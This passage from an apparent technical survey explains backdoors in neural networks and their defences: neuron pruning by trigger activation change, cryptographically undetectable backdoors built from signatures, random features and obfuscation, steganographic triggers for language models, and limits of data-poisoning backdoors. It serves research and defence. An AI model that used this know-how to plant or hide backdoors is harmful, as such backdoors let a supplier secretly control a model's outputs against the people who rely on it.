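Here *f* is the channel's output and *x*′ is the same image with the trigger added. If a channel outputs (2, 1) on an image and (5, 5) once the trigger is present, the difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. The defender averages this length over many images and prunes the channels with the highest averages.

For each of ten earlier attacks, the researchers found a threshold at which this pruning stopped the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. For Grond, pruning the highest-ranked neurons lowered clean accuracy. They conclude that the backdoor's neurons are not easy to distinguish from those that clean images need. They describe TAC as the strongest type of defence because it uses the exact trigger.

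However, a defender with the trigger can do better than TAC, which scores each neuron separately and measures how much its output changes, whether or not the change affects the prediction. Another version of the toy network shows the problem:

*h*₁ = relu(*x*₁ + 10*t*), *h*₂ = relu(*x*₂ + 10*t*), *h*₃ = relu(*t*)

*s* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 5*h*₃

The trigger adds 10 to both *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the two changes cancel in the score, so every output is the same as in the original toy network. The TAC is 10 for *h*₁ and *h*₂ but only 1 for *h*₃.

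| Neurons removed | Clean inputs classified as before (of 4) | Triggered inputs put in class B (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 |
| *h*₁ | 3 | 4 |
| *h*₁, *h*₂ | 3 | 4 |
| *h*₃ | 4 | 1 |

Pruning by TAC removes the two neurons needed for clean inputs and leaves the backdoor fully working. Training a mask on clean and triggered inputs together could instead show that removing only *h*₃ restores normal behaviour.

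In other networks, no mask over neurons would separate the backdoor from normal behaviour, but a decomposition of the weights would. In the earlier example, two neurons carry both signals and have equal TAC. Removing either neuron harms normal behaviour, but subtracting the trigger's rank-one part from the weights does not. The TAC result therefore does not show whether a method such as SafeSeek or targeted decomposition could separate Grond's backdoor from normal behaviour.

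Xu, Koffas and colleagues trained one mask jointly on clean images only, using BTI-DBF's method for separating normal features from backdoor ones. For WaNet and IAD, the features the mask excluded produced much larger errors than those it kept, which suggests a distinct group of backdoor features. Grond's features did not separate as clearly. However, a mask trained without triggered images has no direct information about the trigger's effect. A more decisive test would train the mask on the same images with and without the trigger, require the correct label for both, and then measure attack success and clean accuracy on new images.

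### Proofs that a backdoor is undetectable

Experiments can show only that particular defences fail. Cryptographers have asked whether some backdoors defeat every defence that runs in a reasonable time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a supplier with a secret key that lets them change how the model classifies any input by altering the input slightly.

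"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines two kinds of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one by choosing inputs and reading the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if this remains true when the algorithm also has all the weights. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which covers practical methods such as mask training and trigger inversion.

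Their first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. The supplier adds a signature checker to the classifier, which sets the output when the input contains a valid signature. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

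The resulting backdoor is black-box undetectable. Even someone who has the weights cannot find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ, so trigger inversion will fail. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker, and a defender who inspects the network might recognise it.

They also prove that any network can be rewritten with one extra layer so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent never changes its weights. Fine-tuning would then have no effect on the backdoor, as Liu and colleagues had feared, but a defender would probably notice that it had no effect on the rest of the network either.

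Their second construction is white-box undetectable, but it applies only to simple networks with one hidden layer, such as random Fourier features:

*h*(*x*) = sign(Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)))

Training sets the output weights *w*ᵢ but leaves *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at their starting values, which are normally random. The supplier instead chooses starting values that look random but have a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to any input then reverses the sign of practically every cosine, which reverses the prediction. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that are thought to be hard and that underlie much of modern cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network of ReLU neurons. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the task of detecting whether noisy data vary more in some hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

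A mask over neurons would be of little use against the cosine network, even with triggered inputs. Every neuron contributes to ordinary predictions, and the trigger reverses them all, so no group of neurons belongs only to the backdoor.

### Hiding a backdoor in an obfuscated network

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extend white-box undetectability to networks produced by any training method. They use indistinguishability obfuscation. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its code is very hard to understand, and with this form, no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that behave identically.

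The theorem assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. It also assumes that honest developers obfuscate their own models before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. "Undetectable" therefore means that the backdoored network looks like any other *obfuscated* network. Most released models are not obfuscated, so an obfuscated one would stand out. The defender could not prove that it contained a backdoor, but could refuse to use it.

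Kalavasis and colleagues also describe a version for language models, where the supplier cannot make tiny numerical changes to the input. They assume a suitable method of steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text.

### Recognising a triggered input

The constructions above concern a defender who has the model but no triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives. They define a game with four steps:

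1. The attacker chooses an original function *f* and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects a trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* that differs from *f* at the trigger and on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender sees the function's full description. The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look identical.

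Whether a defender with unlimited computing time can recognise a backdoor depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions from which the attacker chooses. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender is almost certain to succeed if *ε*, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. With a VC dimension of 1,000, a backdoor that affects one input in 100 million is easy to recognise, but one that affects one input in 1,000 may not be.

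The defender labels a sample of random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and compares the two functions' answers on the given input. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input affected by the backdoor, so the new function is unlikely to reproduce it. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote.

Learning the new functions can take exponential time, but the defence is efficient if the class can be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Under these assumptions, an attacker can choose functions for which an efficient defender does essentially no better than guessing, even with the complete model and the trigger, so no efficient form of subnetwork extraction could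 solve this problem.

The theorem depends on functions whose correct outputs look random, so the defender cannot tell from the input what the output should be. By contrast, a person can see that a stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign is mislabelled.

Christiano and colleagues also show how examining a model's internal steps can help detect a backdoor. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer. If the inputs are random bits, only about one in a million reaches a given answer 20 tests deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs such a deep path, so the defender can look for one by counting the tests applied to the suspect input. They call this a mechanistic defence because it uses the way the model computed its answer.

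Looking for rare events at individual steps does not always work, however. Thomas Read found a counterexample, shown here with four inputs that are each true or false:

((*x*₁ or *x*₄*x*₂)*x*₂ or *x*₄*x*₃)*x*₃

Writing two variables side by side means both must be true. The formula gives the same answer as *x*₃*x*₄ except on the trigger, when the first three variables are true and the fourth is false. In a version with 21 variables, only one input in two million is the trigger. Yet every step of the formula receives each combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so no single step looks unusual when the trigger arrives.

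The four-input formula is equivalent to *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ or *x*₃*x*₄. In the longer version of this form, the first term is almost never true on random inputs, which exposes the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence might therefore have to rewrite the formula first. Parameter decomposition similarly replaces neurons with other units.

### With a triggered input in hand

A triggered input helps the defender much more against some constructions than others:

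| Construction | What the theorem assumes | What the defender has without the trigger | What a triggered input adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | one-way functions | queries to the model | no ability to make new triggered inputs |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | hard lattice problems | weights and training data | ability to trigger any input |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | one-way functions, obfuscation, honest models also obfuscated | weights | no ability to make new triggered inputs |
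| Christiano and colleagues, circuits | one-way functions, obfuscation | weights | no efficient way to recognise it as a trigger |

In the first three constructions, a defender who has both the original input and the supplier's altered version can run them and see that the answer changes. For example, a bank could discover that a tiny change to a loan application turns a rejection into an approval. Such a change in the answer is suspicious, although ordinary adversarial examples can look similar. Comparing the outputs does not explain how the backdoor works or remove it.

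Removing a backdoor does not always require the ability to reconstruct its trigger. With the signature backdoor, a defender could trace the altered application to the signature checker and work out which signatures it accepts, but could not produce a new one without the secret key. They could still remove the backdoor by disconnecting the checker.

With random features, the supplier adds the same key to every input, so subtracting the original input from the altered one reveals the key. The defender could then remove the key's direction from all inputs before classifying them, which would make the altered and original versions identical. This should disable that key, but it would also remove some information about the input. The defender can't do this with the obfuscated network, because they can see that the answer changed but can't read the mechanism that changed it well enough to disable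 it.

A defender may also be able to suppress a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to many copies of an input and averaging the model's answers. This works if the supplier's change to the input is much smaller than the noise, but more noise makes the model less accurate. A supplier who knows the noise level can prepare a larger change.

### How close the proofs come to ordinary models

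Goldwasser and colleagues call their random-feature construction a proof of concept, because developers normally train a network's random starting weights. They leave open whether the backdoor could survive that training. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, though it may make a mechanism hard to read in a less formal sense. They add that records of how a model was made might help a defender, since the key used to build their backdoored circuit would make its trigger easy to detect.

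Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out another weakness of the random-feature construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than those the key provides. Their own construction works in deep networks, but the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much.

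The secret here is a change that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output, so it hides differences between inputs instead of producing a chosen payload. The backdoored weights follow nearly the same distribution as honest ones, so nobody could reliably tell them apart even with unlimited computing time. Honest networks of this type also contain pairs of inputs that differ by such a change, but nobody can find them efficiently. Anyone who can produce such a pair almost certainly has the planted secret, and Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that developers could use the secret to prove that they trained a model.

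*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on models closer to those people use. The attack hides a weak signal under random noise in the final layers of a pretrained image classifier. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded at least 93% of the time in three types of network. Three trigger-inversion detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across all the tests, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Fine-tuning only sometimes weakened the backdoor.

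The proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, and it compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has had similar noise added, so it does not show that the backdoored model looks like an ordinary model without that noise. In theory, the noise alone changes no predictions, yet the backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 points less accurate than the originals. Either the noise did affect predictions in these networks, or an accuracy test could help to distinguish the backdoored model from its clean reference. The second possibility would not contradict the theorem, which applies only in the limit of very wide layers. The guarantee also assumes that the defender does not know the trigger. The attack adds the same pattern to every image, so a defender who has one image with and without the pattern could recover it.

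Researchers have built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformer language models so that no efficient search can make the payload appear. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that this construction is not fully white-box undetectable. A defender might therefore see the mechanism in the weights without being able to activate it, as with the signature backdoor.

According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), attackers who can only poison training data cannot obtain this kind of protection. The proof covers backdoors in which only the labels of the training examples carry information about the trigger rule. The attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn from those examples, and if the model can learn the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training.

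Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. The easy rule depended on the number in one secret position, and the hard one on a combination of all 16. With 10,000 triggered examples of the easy rule, the attacker's models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy on new sequences, and the defender's models identified triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. For the hard rule, both sets of models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

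The theorem concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor. One triggered input is not enough for this, because the defender needs a representative sample as large as the attacker's. If the attacker planted the backdoor during pretraining, the defender would have to pretrain the model again to repeat the attacker's procedure.

Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples without knowing the rule, by using trigger inversion to propose inputs and labelling them by whether the payload appeared. Each backdoor activated only when all of its trigger's strings appeared together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.
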